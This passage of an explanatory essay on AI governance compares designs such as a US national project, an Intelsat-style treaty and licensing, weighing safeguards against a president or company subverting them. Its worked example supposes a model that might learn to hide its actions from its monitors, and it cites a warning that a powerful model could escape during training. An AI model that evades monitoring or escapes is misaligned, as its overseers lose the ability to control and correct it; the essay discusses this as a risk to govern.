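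*Open global investment comparisons and critique* collects objections to the plan, including that the US government might break its promise. Bostrom replies that investors still buy American government bonds, so they must expect the country to honour its commitments. But a president would probably be more tempted to seize the world's only superintelligence than to default on a bond. Bostrom accepts a second objection, that the plan offers no route to a pause in AI development, and says a pause would need a different proposal. The researcher Wei Dai objects that the plan would reward company leaders and early investors for increasing the risk to everyone else. Bostrom thinks moral criticism is a better response than punishing them financially for following existing incentives, though he would allow higher taxes.

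### Safeguards inside a national project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should have a national AI project, but asks how to make one less dangerous. Her main safeguard is to divide authority. A board of technical experts would approve the training of each new model and limit what existing models may do. Internal auditors would examine how the project managed its risks. A separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage, so that the estimate would not come from people who wanted to continue.

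Technical staff would have to report to the project's leaders regularly, perhaps every quarter, and whenever they increased computing by a set amount or found a dangerous ability. Both staff and leaders could stop the work in an emergency. An employee who disagreed with a safety decision could argue the case anonymously through someone else. Urgent warnings would travel through a system like one that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959. In its first year, that system cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

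The project would also limit its use of AI to speed up its own research and have a plan in case someone inside tried to seize power.

Hadshar and Davidson doubt that checks would hold once a project was very powerful, and their doubt applies to these rules too. A president could dismiss the board, and if the army and the police depended on the project's AI, perhaps nobody could make him reinstate the board. Hastings-Woodhouse's safeguards would catch many mistakes by people who wanted to be careful but do much less to restrain anyone else.

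One possible answer, found in both the international plan and Open Global Investment, is to give power over the project to people the president cannot dismiss. Foreign governments could hold the keys to the data centres, and private owners could go to court. This is stronger than a rule that depends on one government's restraint. Yet American soldiers could occupy data centres in the United States, and engineers might disable the switches or copy the weights before anyone abroad noticed. In their paper on Intelsat, MacAskill and Hadshar leave open whether technical measures could still enforce an agreement after one member had gained a decisive advantage. These measures look useful before that point, while the United States still needs its partners, but there is little reason to rely on them afterwards.

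The designs also differ in how they share AI, deal with rivals and could go wrong:

| Design | Who gets access | What keeps rivals out | How someone could subvert it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed companies | Customers, after approval | Licences and control of chips, which stop only unlicensed developers | A company hides results or wins over its regulator |
| Allied partnership | The US first, then users in member countries | First claim on the best chips | Washington ignores its allies |
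| Intelsat for AGI | Members, and other countries that obey the limits | A ban on large training runs, with trade penalties | The US seizes the data centres on its soil |
| Exclusive laboratory | All members share what it judges safe | A worldwide ban | A member trains AI in secret, or staff steal the models |
| Open Global Investment | Customers, within the host government's rules | Nothing, unless the government favours one company | The government seizes the company, or a few shareholders dominate it |
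| National project | Whomever the government chooses | Control of chips, or a new law | The president dismisses or ignores the board |

### One risky training run

Suppose Tamarind, the invented company from the ladder of control, is two months ahead of a competitor and wants to start a training run of 10²⁸ operations. A test on its last model suggests that the next one might learn to hide its actions from the people monitoring it.

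Under a licensing system, Tamarind submits a safety case that leaves out the test. An evaluator inside the company who has seen the result tells the regulator, which refuses permission for the run. If Tamarind starts anyway, inspectors will probably notice that its chips are in use. The licence could fail to stop the run if the evaluator never saw the test, or if a minister afraid of China pressed the regulator to approve it. Tamarind might also get around the licence by splitting the work into several runs, each just below the legal limit, unless the law counted them together.

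In the Intelsat design, Tamarind works under contract and needs the project's permission to start a training run. The draft treaty does not list this as a major decision, so the American representatives could approve the run with their 52 per cent of the vote even if every other country objected.

The other members would have one legal argument, that the training run broke the project's scaling policy. The project must follow this policy, which sets safety conditions for building larger models and needs two-thirds of the votes to pass. The members could make this argument if the policy ruled out training when a model might evade monitoring. But the treaty also makes enforcement of its agreements a major decision, so the objectors would need two-thirds of the votes, and the United States could block that.

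The founders could still threaten to switch off the data centres or withhold chipmaking equipment, but a government might hesitate to wreck the project and an alliance over one ambiguous test. After the training run, the founders could refuse to let anyone deploy the model. However, Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a powerful model could escape or do harm while developers were still training it or using it internally.

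MacAskill could fix this by adding the largest training runs to the list of major decisions and keeping the rule that six of the nine founders must agree. Any four could then block Tamarind's run. They could also block safe runs, and if they did so often, Washington might decide to build AGI alone.
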